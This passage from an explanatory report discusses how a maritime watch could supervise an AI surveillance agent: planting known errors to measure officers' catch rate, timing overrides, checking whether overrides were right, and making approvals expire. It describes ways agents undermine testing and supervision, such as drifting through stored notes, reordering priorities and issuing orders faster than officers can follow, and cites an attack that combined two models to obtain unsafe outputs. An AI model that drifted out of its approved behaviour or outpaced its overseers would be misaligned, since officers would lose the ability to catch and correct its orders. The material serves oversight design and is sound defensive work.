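The officers can test whether they would catch such an order by planting one like it. Reid and colleagues suggest using invented failures, outputs already known to be wrong, or replays of near misses. Reviewers can first judge real past cases with plenty of time, and the organisation can then compare those judgements with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. The enforcing program must block any planted order that an officer approves, so it never reaches a satellite company.

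The sampling calculation uses the officers' catch rate, but 20 planted errors give only a rough estimate of it. If officers catch 12 of them, their true catch rate could be as low as 39 percent, and 300 checks that find no errors would then show only that the agent's error rate is below about 2.6 percent. If officers catch 120 of 200, the plausible range for their catch rate narrows to between 53 and 67 percent. The watch would have to spread those 200 errors over many weeks, because officers who expect a planted error every few minutes will look harder than usual.

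The watch should measure the time it takes to notice a bad order separately from the time it takes to stop it. An officer who notices a bad order in five minutes may then spend 20 looking for someone with the authority to cancel it. Giving the officer that authority would help, but more training in reading radar images wouldn't. The watch should also compare the total time in each drill, rather than the average, with the intervention window. If the window is 30 minutes and ten drills average 25, three of them could still have taken 40.

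The watch should also check whether overrides proved right. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine, so a high rate could mean either. Suppose officers override 50 orders in a month, and later evidence shows they were right about 35. The other 15 made things worse, or at least no better. The watch would also need to check a sample of the orders the officers approved, to see how many they should have overridden.

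When officers override the agent, nobody takes the image it selected, so the evidence needed to judge the override is often missing. The officers could order both images for a few overrides chosen at random and compare them. Two extra images a day would use 5 percent of the budget and give 100 comparisons in 50 days.

Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. A watch may therefore find its own results more useful than any published percentage.

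### What military testing leaves out

Armed forces have many ways to test a system before using it, but far fewer ways to test whether people can supervise an agent. In August 2026, Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 practices. They identified eight assumptions behind those practices and argued that AI agents weaken all of them. The table applies the assumptions to the maritime watch.

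| Assumption | How the watch's agent could break it |
|---|---|
| Testers can describe the range of possible behaviour | It combines permitted actions in ways nobody listed |
| Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses which web pages to read |
| The connected tools and databases stay the same | Someone gives it a sixth channel after testing |
| Repeated trials give comparable results | A different first search leads to a different night's work |
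| Test results stay valid until someone changes the system | Its stored notes change its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole behaves | Two agents with sound plans compete for one satellite |
| A person can supervise the system | Its orders arrive faster than an officer can understand them |

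Parts that are mostly safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. In a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, attackers got unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone.

Richard and colleagues looked for ways to recover the first seven assumptions but did not assess human supervision. They give two reasons. First, supervision depends on the operator and the system together, and testing it requires experiments with people, which the documents they reviewed don't cover. Second, judging whether an officer relies too much on an agent requires knowing how reliable the agent is, and an agent whose behaviour keeps changing has no stable record from which to judge its reliability.

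Both are fair reasons to limit a study, but the limits leave a gap in the evidence for projects such as Agent Network, whose safety case depends partly on commanders. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that until criteria for supervision exist, a promise of human oversight rests on an operator being present. An organisation can still plant errors and time its officers' responses now, even if it can't yet say how much they should rely on the agent.

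The study is also limited to public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The researchers chose about a dozen interviewees through personal contacts. They inferred the weaknesses by comparing agents' properties with descriptions of test methods, without testing an agent in operation.

### Narrow claims and expiring approval

Richard and colleagues conclude that existing evidence can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for maritime surveillance". A test result supports a claim about real operations only if there is a sound argument that the test resembled them, and for agents that argument is usually the weakest part of the case. A narrower claim needs a shorter argument. For example, the watch might claim that an agent using five named channels and following up to 1,000 ships can't exceed its image budget or contact a company that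 isn't on the list. Engineers could test this by trying to make the agent do each of these things.

Other narrow claims could cover how much the agent's choices vary when it repeats the same night's work, or whether reviewers can recognise an unsafe series of steps that ends in an acceptable answer. Richard and colleagues think such claims are achievable if the test methods mature, but many of those methods come from preliminary papers and have not been tried in military command. Narrow claims also leave a lot out, so the agent could satisfy every claim about its budget and permitted companies and still send the radar pass to port A.

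Approval to use an agent should expire because the evidence for it goes out of date. An agent that remembers past work may behave differently in its tenth week than in its first, even if nobody has updated the software and nothing has prompted a new test. Richard and colleagues therefore treat approval as a continuing decision, with set expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. They draw on fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine, where regulators already deal with systems that change while in use.

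For the watch, approval might end after 90 days, or sooner if someone replaces the model or adds a channel. The officers could also keep an unchanged copy of the agent they approved and regularly give both versions the same reports. If the copy would photograph the strait and the working agent would photograph port A, someone should find out why, because the difference could be a fault or could mean that the working agent has learned something useful. Richard and colleagues found no settled threshold for how much change should trigger a new test, so the officers would have to choose one.
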